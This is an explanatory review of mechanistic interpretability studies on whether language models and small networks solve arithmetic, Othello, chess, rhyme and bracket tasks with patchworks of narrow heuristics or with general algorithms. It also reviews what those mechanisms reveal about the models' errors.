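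This history starts after the model could already do some arithmetic, so it does not show how the first rules appeared or whether they came suddenly. The model, Pythia-6.9B, was also poor at arithmetic even at the end of training, getting only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It got 75% of divisions right, but half of the division questions had the answer 0. Llama3-8B, which got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, may have developed its rules differently.

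### Local rules on an Othello board

Researchers have found a similar mechanism in a small model that predicts moves in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* introduced the model, now known as Othello-GPT, which learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier ones. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but its internal activity contained a representation of the board that the researchers could use to control its predictions.

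A model that represents a game board internally could work out the board's state with many heuristics instead of a general algorithm. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose that a network contains a world model if a simple function can read the state of the world from its internal activity. This definition leaves open how the network computes that state. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of computer-generated games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time and represented the board in similar ways. These results strengthen the case that such models learn the board, but they don't show how the models compute its state.

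The 2024 case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces part of that computation in Othello-GPT and describes a rule about four neighbouring squares, A4 to D4. If the opponent has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, one neuron pushes the model's internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. An earlier neuron blocks the rule if B4 is empty. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the board. The rule applies only to these squares, so the same situation elsewhere on the board needs another rule. The case study presents it as a natural hypothesis that the model has many similar rules, and leaves verification to later work.

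The team found broader evidence in how the model identifies legal moves. There are 1,036 board patterns that each make a particular move legal. The team identified 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly, and together they cover about three quarters of the patterns. Switching off neurons of this kind in the middle and late layers, apart from the last, lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and hardly affected other moves. That drop is modest, since each move should get a probability of about 10% when ten are legal. The team's best guess was that the model uses a patchwork of heuristics, though the team could not rule out that it had also learned a compact algorithm.

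Other researchers replied that the model's design may leave few alternatives to a patchwork. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move, for up to 60 moves. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and it cannot feed the finished board from one move into its calculation for the next. Rough guesses that correct one another may be close to the best such a model can do. If so, a patchwork in Othello-GPT is weak evidence about models that can write down intermediate results and use them later.

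A more fundamental objection is that any algorithm can look like a patchwork when its steps all run at once. A computer chip that adds two numbers also uses many simple operations, each of which handles only a few digits and can't add the numbers by itself. The chip's method is an algorithm because a short description generates all the operations. So finding many local rules in a model isn't enough to show that it lacks an algorithm. Researchers also have to check whether the rules follow from a short description or differ irregularly from case to case.

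A direct test of the Othello rules failed to confirm them. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, based on a bachelor's thesis, looked for neurons that detect when a line of discs has to change colour. Each rule specified the square at the end of the line, the direction and the number of discs. For each move, the author kept the neurons whose rules applied and set all the others in the layer to their average values. If the model relied on these rules, it should still have changed the right discs. It did no better than when every neuron was set to its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons remained active that the result is weak evidence for the rules.

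The author calls this "mild evidence against" the heuristic account. The evidence is mild because the test covered only one narrow family of rules and, as the author admits, the code may have contained a bug. The author also found that attention heads copy the colours of discs from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that changed a disc's colour. Approximating the attention layers this way reproduced 82% of what they did to the colours on the internal board. So at least part of the calculation seems to be a fairly uniform copying process, which the local rules then adjust.

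### Two paths to 36 + 59

Researchers at Anthropic found a more orderly combination of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model adds 36 and 59. Because a single neuron often serves several unrelated purposes, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of features, units that are usually easier to interpret than neurons. They traced which features influenced which others and could then test the resulting account by changing activity in the original model.

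The calculation follows two paths at once. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but if "near 92" means within about five, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

The approximate path resembles the range heuristics in Llama3-8B. The last-digit path is exact, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to a memorised addition table for single digits, which people use too. The model therefore seems to combine an exact procedure for the last digit with a rough estimate of the total.

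The same features also work in text very different from plain sums. The one for 6 plus 9, which covers only that pair of digits, is active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It is also active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

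The model's description of its method was wrong. When asked how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the researchers found the same two paths as before. A correct description of column addition is therefore poor evidence that a model has used it.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to present. The approximate copy also differs from the original model. The example shows that two such paths exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how much of the model's arithmetic depends on them.

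### Are the rules parts of a larger method?

If one path can handle the last digit, others might handle the tens and the hundreds. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for such paths in four models from 2024 (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B). They identified neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one place, such as the units, and copied their activity from one sum to another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying the units activity from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 578 to 573.

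This often worked in Llama 3 8B, where it changed exactly the intended digit of an addition in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 69% for the hundreds. In the 70B model, the figures were only 15% to 34%. The groups of neurons were also very large, averaging about 60% of each layer in Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed, so they probably include many neurons that contribute little.

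Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent heuristics are parts of this digit-by-digit method. A neuron for results between 900 and 999 is also a neuron for a 9 in the hundreds place, and they found one in the hundreds group. They found a neuron for even results in the units group, which fits because the last digit determines whether a number is even. However, they looked at only a small selection of neurons, and a range such as 150 to 180 doesn't correspond to any single digit.

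Column addition also needs a way to carry, and the digit groups don't seem to provide one. Baeumel and colleagues copied the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 plus 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. The model's answer shifted mainly towards 572, but it should have shifted towards 582 if the units group passed on the carry. The model gets sums with carries right, so some other part of it must handle them. These experiments support a more organised mechanism than an unordered collection of rules, but they don't establish a complete algorithm. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a more unified method, in which models represent numbers as points on a helix.

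### Newer models and longer answers

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) uses the methods of Nikankin and colleagues to look for heuristic neurons in Llama-3-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. It focuses on neurons that matter whether a question is written in symbols, words or computer code. In Llama-3-8B, 94% to 100% of these shared neurons matched at least one heuristic type across addition, subtraction and multiplication. For addition, the most common type was digit patterns in the result (808 neurons), followed by remainders (596) and ranges (387), although one neuron could count towards several types. Switching off the shared neurons sharply reduced faithfulness, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

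The replication makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke, but it uses the same 60% threshold and the same categories. It also doesn't extend the finding to current systems, because all the language models in these arithmetic studies date from 2024 or earlier. Most are base models, which have not had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

How a model divides numbers into tokens matters too. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model might work differently if it reads and writes one digit at a time, and results for Gemma 2 9B, which does this, support them. Given "347 + 231 =", such a model first writes only the 5 of 578 and works out the other digits later. Baeumel and colleagues found that when Gemma produces the 5, most of its late neurons depend on the hundreds digits. A smaller group depends on the tens digits, possibly to check for a carry,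 and none depend on the units digits.

Written reasoning divides a problem further. A model that writes out column addition needs to add only two digits and a carry at each step, and it can read the earlier steps from its own text. Each step could still rely on heuristics while the steps together follow a general algorithm. The evidence from single-token answers therefore applies most directly to what a model computes between one token and the next. It tells us much less about how a current model handles a long problem when it can write out its work.

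## Do models also learn general algorithms?

The arithmetic studies found many narrow rules and no complete procedure, but some networks do learn one. The clearest case is a very small network that does modular addition, where counting restarts from zero at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out in detail how the network does this.

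Researchers trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design behind today's language models, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with sums starting again from zero at 113. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible sums in training and eventually got nearly all the others right, so it can't have been using a lookup table.

### Addition by rotation

On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 = 2. Each hour is a turn of 30°, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. The two turns together make 420°, which points in the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

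A network has no dial to turn, but it can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the combined angle, using only multiplication and addition:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

The cosine and sine are −0.87 and 0.5 for the number 5, and 0 and −1 for the number 9. The combined cosine is therefore (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5, and the combined sine is (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, so the answer is 2.

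The network then scores every candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the result. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours on the clock score 0.87, which is only slightly lower. The network widens this gap by using several dials that turn at different speeds and adding up their scores. The table shows this for 5 + 9, with one dial that turns 30° per hour and another that turns 150°.

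| Candidate answer | 30° dial | 150° dial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| **2** | 1.00 | 1.00 | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

This last step resembles a heuristic patchwork because the model adds up several contributions for each candidate answer and picks the one with the highest total. But the contributions all come from one short formula, cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the speed of the dial and c is the candidate answer.

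Nanda and colleagues found five such dials in the trained network. Removing any one of them made its predictions much worse, while removing every other wave-like component of the logits cut the error by 70%. This is much stronger evidence than researchers have for any mechanism in a large language model, because it shows that the network depends on these dials and almost nothing else. But the algorithm is general only within its domain. The network learned a separate position for each of the 113 numbers, so it cannot add a number outside that set, such as 200.

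### How rotation replaced memorised sums

During its first 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network memorised them and stayed poor at new ones. The rotation circuit formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, although accuracy on new sums hardly changed. The researchers tracked this by removing the five dials at each stage, which increasingly damaged the network's answers on the sums it had memorised. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

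The network seems to switch from memorising to rotation because of weight decay, a training setting that constantly shrinks its adjustable numbers. Rotation does the whole task with smaller numbers than memorising does, so the network gradually comes to rely on it. The network never switched when it was trained without weight decay or a similar pressure.

Researchers call this late change grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that a network's internal complexity typically falls during grokking, as we would expect if a compact method replaces a long list of answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method, based on rotation, in a network that generates images. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition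 in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings lead to different circuits for the same sums, but proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies them.

Nikankin and colleagues doubt that results from such small, specialised networks carry over to large language models, and in Pythia-6.9B they saw no compact procedure replace the heuristics during training. The small network also trained only on the same 3,800 or so sums, repeated thousands of times, whereas a language model's arithmetic examples are scattered through a huge variety of text.

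### A helix inside language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark nevertheless found signs of rotation in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, when they add numbers from 0 to 99. The models seem to represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix.

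In the earlier example, 36 + 59, the two numbers are at 0.6 and 0.9 of a turn on the dial with a period of 10. These add up to 1.5 turns, which is the position of every number that ends in 5. On the dial with a period of 100, the numbers are at 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn, which add up to 0.95, the position of 95. The line then distinguishes 95 from 195.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched its activity for one number into a sum with a different number. The real activity, which has 4,096 components, raised the logit of the matching answer by up to 8.34. A helix with nine components raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial of the same size raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore contains most of the information about the number that the model uses to add. Attention heads carry the helices for the two numbers to the final position, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for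 the sum, and later layers turn it into logits.

The evidence is weakest for the middle step. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that a helix for the sum appears, but they could not isolate the calculation that produces it. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities, and they allow that rotation may be only one of several methods. The theory also has the least support in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Llama3.1-8B got 98% of the sums right and GPT-J got 80.5%, but the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the design of Llama's neurons explains this.

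An earlier study had found similar wave-like features in language models. Nikankin and colleagues accepted that finding but considered the features only part of a more complex mechanism, in which many heuristics use them. The same could be true of the helix. A neuron for even sums could use the dial with a period of 2, and a neuron for sums that end in 5 could use the dial with a period of 10. The helix study and the heuristics study may thus describe many of the same neurons in different ways.

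Kantamneni and Tegmark took the 1% of GPT-J's neurons that mattered most and replaced each one's input with a value from a helix formula. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. A fairly compact formula therefore describes most of what these neurons do, and extra rules may account for some of the rest.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a harder test, because no formula gives the best move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural-network chess engine. Leela normally combines its network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. The researchers ran the network without the search program to see whether the network had learned to look ahead on its own, in a single pass through its 15 layers.

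They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move and a best line of at least three moves (the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move). They discarded the puzzles that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left 22,500. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

Leela's network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers found a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activity from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. If Leela looks ahead, copying the activity for the square where the third move ends (h4 in the example) should strongly affect its choice of first move.

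It was. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The changed square and the square of the first move also mattered, as expected. The largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged only 0.55.

The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Blocking this one link, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the legal moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers blocked what these heads carried away from the third-move square, so that the network could no longer compute what the piece would do there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in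 60% of cases. A simple probe could also read the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy.

These results are hard to explain with rules that react only to the current position, but they don't show that Leela compares several lines of play, which is what chess players usually mean by calculating. Jenner and colleagues also chose positions where look-ahead was most likely, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. Leela's training may have helped it learn to look ahead, because the network learned from the results of explicit searches by an earlier version. It probably handles easier positions with simpler rules.

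### Planning the next few words

Language models get no such training signal from a search program, but there is some evidence that they plan. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" influenced the next line before the model reached the rhyme. Changing the planned word changed the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

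Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both caused it to produce that word later and shaped the text in between. Predicting the word in advance is not enough, because anyone can predict the later terms of the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 without planning them.

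In their simplest test, models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to have already planned the word "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably got the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always chose "a". When the researchers switched off the features for the planned word, the models that had chosen "an" correctly did so less often. When they made the same features five times as strong in cases the models had got wrong, accuracy improved greatly.

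Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. The researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The larger models then ended the next line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. The models represented a target rhyme in advance but did little to prepare for it, since the words before the rhyme suited the new sound no better than the original words did.

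Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn planning piecemeal, with different circuits for different tasks, and that they learn common tasks first. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly finds that where planning information forms varies with model size and architecture. A model may therefore plan well enough to choose between "a" and "an" but hardly plan at all for a rhyme. Evidence of planning counts against the view that models are only patchworks of heuristics, but the planning found so far is uneven. All the models studied are also far weaker than the current leading ones.

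### Is the distinction sharp?

Some researchers defend a stronger version of the patchwork view, in which models consist entirely of heuristics. They count any simple, local function as a heuristic and allow later layers to use its output. By this definition, Leela's knight heads are heuristics, and look-ahead results from many such rules passing their outputs along. The rotation circuit would also qualify, as a set of small multiplications and additions.

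Critics object that, with enough rules, this definition fits any computation, so it predicts nothing about how a model will behave. Defenders largely concede this, but they also claim that people will be able to understand the individual rules and how they combine, which researchers can test. Simple rules don't guarantee this. Every logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, but a list of billions of gates explains very little. Critics therefore want limits, such as requiring each rule to depend on fewer than five others or to serve only a few purposes.

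The claim about arithmetic is narrower and easier to test. In arithmetic, the effects of the rules add up. If one rule needs another's output, their order matters, and "bag" is no longer a good description. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that predicts the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. By that definition, the complete rotation method is not a heuristic. The paper also states that its methods can't identify a unique mechanism, so a description in terms of heuristics may fit a model that computes its answers in another way.

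Correct answers alone can't show whether a model has learned a general algorithm. Li and colleagues point out that a program could track a game of tic-tac-toe perfectly with a lookup table of move sequences. A large enough set of rules could also match column addition on all 90,601 pairs of numbers from 0 to 300. The two methods would differ only on numbers outside that range, where column addition still works but there may be no rules to apply. Predicting a model's failures therefore requires knowing which method it uses.

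A model can also be partly algorithmic, if a few rules generate most of its answers and many exceptions cover the rest. Li and colleagues think many networks may combine a world model with assorted heuristics. Beckmann and Queloz argue that compact circuits and cruder rules coexist in the same language model, and that researchers should ask which of them handles a given task.

### From narrow rules to long procedures

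Writing out its reasoning is another way a model can apply narrow rules generally. There are only 200 ways to combine two digits with or without a carry. A model that knows the sum for each can add 4,758 and 3,694 one column at a time: 8 + 4 is 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1; 5 + 9 + 1 is 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1; 7 + 6 + 1 is 14, so it writes 4 and carries 1; and 4 + 3 + 1 is 8, which gives 8,452. The same steps work for numbers of any length, as long as the model can still find the right column in numbers longer than those it has seen.

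In theory, even a linear predictor, one of the simplest kinds of model, can carry out any algorithm if it produces the intermediate steps one by one. A model's ability to work through a procedure in writing is therefore weak evidence that it uses a sophisticated mechanism within each step.

Tests of GPT-4 on shift ciphers show how heuristics and general algorithms can mix. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". A shift of 13 is by far the most common in ordinary text, and GPT-4 was unusually good at it, probably because it had learned rules for that case. For other shifts, it did better on short ones than on long ones. We would expect this pattern if it moved along the alphabet step by step and sometimes made a mistake. A defender of heuristics could call this a narrow rule for moving one place, which the model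 can repeat only so many times. A narrow rule repeated as often as the task requires is also a general procedure with an imperfect step, so the two sides are describing the same mechanism.

The models that produced the mathematical results of 2026, such as the computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, cannot simply have recalled the solutions, because nobody had solved these problems before. The proofs also show that AI systems can build long, correct arguments that go far beyond the answers in their training data. If these models are mostly patchworks of heuristics, then patchworks can do original research when they work in many steps. So finding that a model relies on heuristics is no reason to expect its abilities to stay modest.

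The proofs don't show how a model chose each step. A system can make many attempts and keep only those that pass a check. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which a proof checker could identify. A correct proof is therefore evidence about the whole system, including the written steps, the repeated attempts and the checking. Researchers would have to examine the models themselves to learn what happens within a step, and Hanna and Ameisen note that circuit studies of open models with more than 8 billion parameters are still rare.

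## Do a model's heuristics explain which questions it gets wrong?

Researchers identified the arithmetic heuristics from questions that models answered correctly, so the heuristics may not explain the wrong answers. Nikankin and colleagues checked this by comparing 50 questions that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. They considered two possible causes of error. The model might have too few heuristics for some questions, or it might have enough, but some neurons might fail to activate when they should or add too little to the right answer's logit.

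Nikankin and colleagues first counted the neurons whose rules fit each question. The questions the model got wrong had more of these neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. They then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the right answer's logit. On average the total was slightly higher for the questions the model got right, and they concluded that weak support for the right answer is the main cause of error.

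The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the difference was small and came from only 100 questions. The total support for the right answer also doesn't determine whether the model gives it. If the rules add 5.0 to 158 and 4.0 to 168, the model answers 158. If they add 5.5 to 158 and 6.0 to 168, it answers 168, although the right answer now has more support. Whether the model answers correctly depends on the right answer's lead over its strongest rival, and the comparison left out the rivals. Nobody could have used these two measurements to predict which 50 questions the model would get wrong.

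### Missing rules, competing rules and faulty routing

A patchwork of heuristics can produce a wrong answer in several ways, and each needs a different fix. The table uses the earlier example, 226 − 68 = 158.

| Fault | What happens | What should repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | No neuron favours results between 130 and 160, so 158 and 168 tie | Training that adds the rule |
| Competing rules | The rules for 158 work, but other rules together add more to 168 | Strengthening the reliable rules or weakening the others |
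| Faulty routing | The rules for 158 exist, but information about "68" doesn't reach them properly, so they stay inactive | Giving the neurons the activity they have when the model succeeds |

Routing here means the work of the attention heads and earlier neurons that bring information about the question to the neurons that use it.

These faults also lead to different predictions. A missing rule should cause errors on every question that depends on it, whatever the wording. Faulty routing should cause errors on only some wordings of a question. Errors from competing rules depend on how strong each rule is, so a list of the rules would not be enough to predict these errors.

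### Sums whose tens digits add up to nine

In one case, researchers did find a heuristic that predicts errors in advance. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which write numbers one digit at a time from the left. To add 147 and 255, the models must choose the hundreds digit first. The correct digit is 4 only because 7 + 5 carries a 1 into the tens, and 4 + 5 + 1 then carries a 1 into the hundreds.

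The researchers propose that the models look only one digit ahead. Tens digits that add up to 8 or less never produce a carry, and those that add up to 10 or more always do. If they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the units digits, so a model that ignores the units has to guess whether the hundreds digit is 3 or 4.

Baeumel and colleagues tested this with five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. The models had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the tens digits added up to 9, and did well in the other three. Anyone who knew the heuristic could have predicted which sums would be difficult. Just before the models wrote the hundreds digit, a probe of their internal activity could read the answer's units digit with less than 24% accuracy, which also fits this account.

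The heuristic is worse at predicting how often the models fail. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that it should get 97.4% of first digits right, and the models got between 94.6% and 98.0%. But this calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely, when 9 is the most common. If every digit is equally common, 10 out of 100 pairs add up to 9, and guessing on those would give 95% accuracy. Only Mistral did that badly, and only when the prompt contained no worked example. Even if every error in the other three tests was on a pair that adds up to 9, the models got 70% to 80% of those pairs right, so they must have had some information about the units.

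The heuristic is less reliable when there are more numbers to add. With four numbers, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3, and 9 of the 37 possible totals of the tens digits leave the carry uncertain. Accuracy on the first digit fell as the number of terms grew, as expected if the model uses this heuristic.

This is the clearest example of a missing rule, because the models have no reliable way to take the units into account in time. Unlike the catalogue of neurons in Llama3-8B, this approach predicts the errors from one limit on the whole procedure, without listing individual rules.

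### Right digits behind wrong answers

A probe can sometimes recover the right digit from a model's activity even when the model writes a different one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) collected 800 three-digit additions, half of which Gemma 2 2B got wrong. They concentrated on the first digit, where most of the model's errors occurred. In the last few layers, a probe read the first digit of the right answer with over 90% accuracy. Even if all the probe's mistakes were on questions the model got wrong, it found the right digit for at least about 80% of those questions.

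A probe that can read the two numbers might do the addition itself. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where probes could already read each digit of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. The right answer became readable only in much later layers, so the probe was probably using something the model had computed. They conclude that the model holds partial, noisy information about the right answer and doesn't fully use it.

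The choice of questions may have made the probe's task easier. If most of the model's errors are close calls between two neighbouring digits, then in a sample where half the answers are wrong, a close call will usually be an error. The probe could then score well by picking the runner-up whenever the top two digits are nearly tied. Even so, this would only work if the right digit was the runner-up, so the model must have given it considerable support. This suggests that the model did not completely lack relevant rules.

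Sun and colleagues also used probes to detect errors before the model answered, with over 90% accuracy. Probes trained on plain sums could also identify wrong steps in written solutions to word problems, with over 80% accuracy. But asking the model to redo the steps they flagged corrected at most 11% of the wrong ones, though it made no correct steps wrong.

### Reliable components that lose to unreliable ones

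The best evidence for competing rules comes from a very simple programming task. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, tested whether seven models could close the right number of brackets. After "print(str(str(454", for example, the model should write three closing brackets, which its vocabulary contains as a single token. All seven models were nearly perfect when the code needed one or two brackets. With three or four, their results were very uneven:

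| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four GPT-2 models, did worst on three brackets. A forecast based on the three smaller models would have missed this.

Rai and colleagues examined the attention heads and neurons that add directly to the final logits. For each one, they checked which of the four bracket tokens it raised most. They counted a head or neuron as reliable for a given number of brackets if it favoured the right token at least 70% of the time. Most reliable heads and neurons were reliable for only one number. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads, 27 were reliable for one number, six for two, and one for all four. That last head favoured the right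 token almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96%.

A single attention head can do better than the whole model because the model's other components also affect the output, and many of them raise the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one. For instance, one CodeLlama neuron raises the score of the token for four brackets when the code needs four, but it always raises the score of the token for three as well. The model gets the answer right only if the errors of many such components roughly cancel out, or if the reliable components are strong enough to outweigh them.

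The researchers then strengthened the most reliable heads by multiplying their output by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's score from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every version of the task, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. Strengthening 20 heads hardly changed CodeLlama's score on a general programming test.

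These repairs show that most of the models already had components that could identify the right token, so their errors were not due to a missing rule. The repairs are weaker evidence that the unreliable components caused the errors, because Rai and colleagues only strengthened components. Weakening those that favour the wrong token would be a more direct test. The test prompts also differed from the ones used to choose the heads only in the number inside the brackets, and the researchers acknowledge that such artificial data may exaggerate the benefit. They also could not explain why the method failed on GPT-2 Small, which had about as many suitable heads as GPT-2 Medium.

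The same method helped less with arithmetic. Strengthening 30 attention heads raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%, but Llama3-8B's only from 74% to 80%. Llama3-8B's accuracy on addition rose from 82% to 84%. These results are a poor test of whether arithmetic rules compete, because the method strengthened attention heads and not the neurons that act as rules. Some of the gain may have come from better routing of information.

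### The same sum in digits and in words

If a model has the rules for a sum but sometimes fails to use them, rewording the sum should change whether the model gets it right. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in three languages.

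To find the neurons behind each answer, they compared pairs of questions such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model giving its answer to the first question rather than its answer to the second. The 1% of neurons with the largest contributions in digit questions formed the digit circuit. They found a circuit for each language in the same way and measured the overlap between circuits, which is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either.

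| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each set are also in the other. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit tended to be better at sums in English. With only 13 models, this could be because stronger models have both more overlap and higher accuracy.

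The results for individual questions are more informative, because they compare answers from the same model. de Varda and colleagues measured how strongly each question engaged the digit circuit. In English, stronger engagement went with right answers in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. Answers were almost always wrong when engagement was low and still often wrong when it was high, so the researchers could predict failure more confidently than success.

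A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between right and wrong answers. Entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is a much simpler measure than engagement. It did at least as well in Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which the researchers compared several predictors. In English, entropy accounted for 11.9% of the variation and engagement for 11.0%. In Spanish, the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%. Engagement still added some information, but entropy is the better place to start for anyone who only wants to know which answers to distrust.

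In the same model, de Varda and colleagues built a version of the digit circuit from 400 wrongly answered digit questions. Engagement of this circuit did not predict success in English (a correlation of −0.05, compared with 0.38 for a circuit built from right answers). The neurons that matter most when the model fails therefore seem to differ from those that matter when it succeeds. If so, researchers who study only right answers may miss part of the mechanism behind wrong ones.

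Naganna and colleagues also tried to repair the failures. They gave their three Llama models the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Of 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3.2-1B got 21% right in symbols, 48% in word problems and 73% in code. So for at least half of the multiplications, the model was able to find the answer but got it wrong in symbols.

The researchers took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another. They then took the neurons that mattered in all three formats and copied their activity from the successful run into the failed one, at the position where the answer appears. In Llama-3-8B, copying the activity of neurons that ranked in roughly the top 50 of their layer in every format corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected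 almost none.

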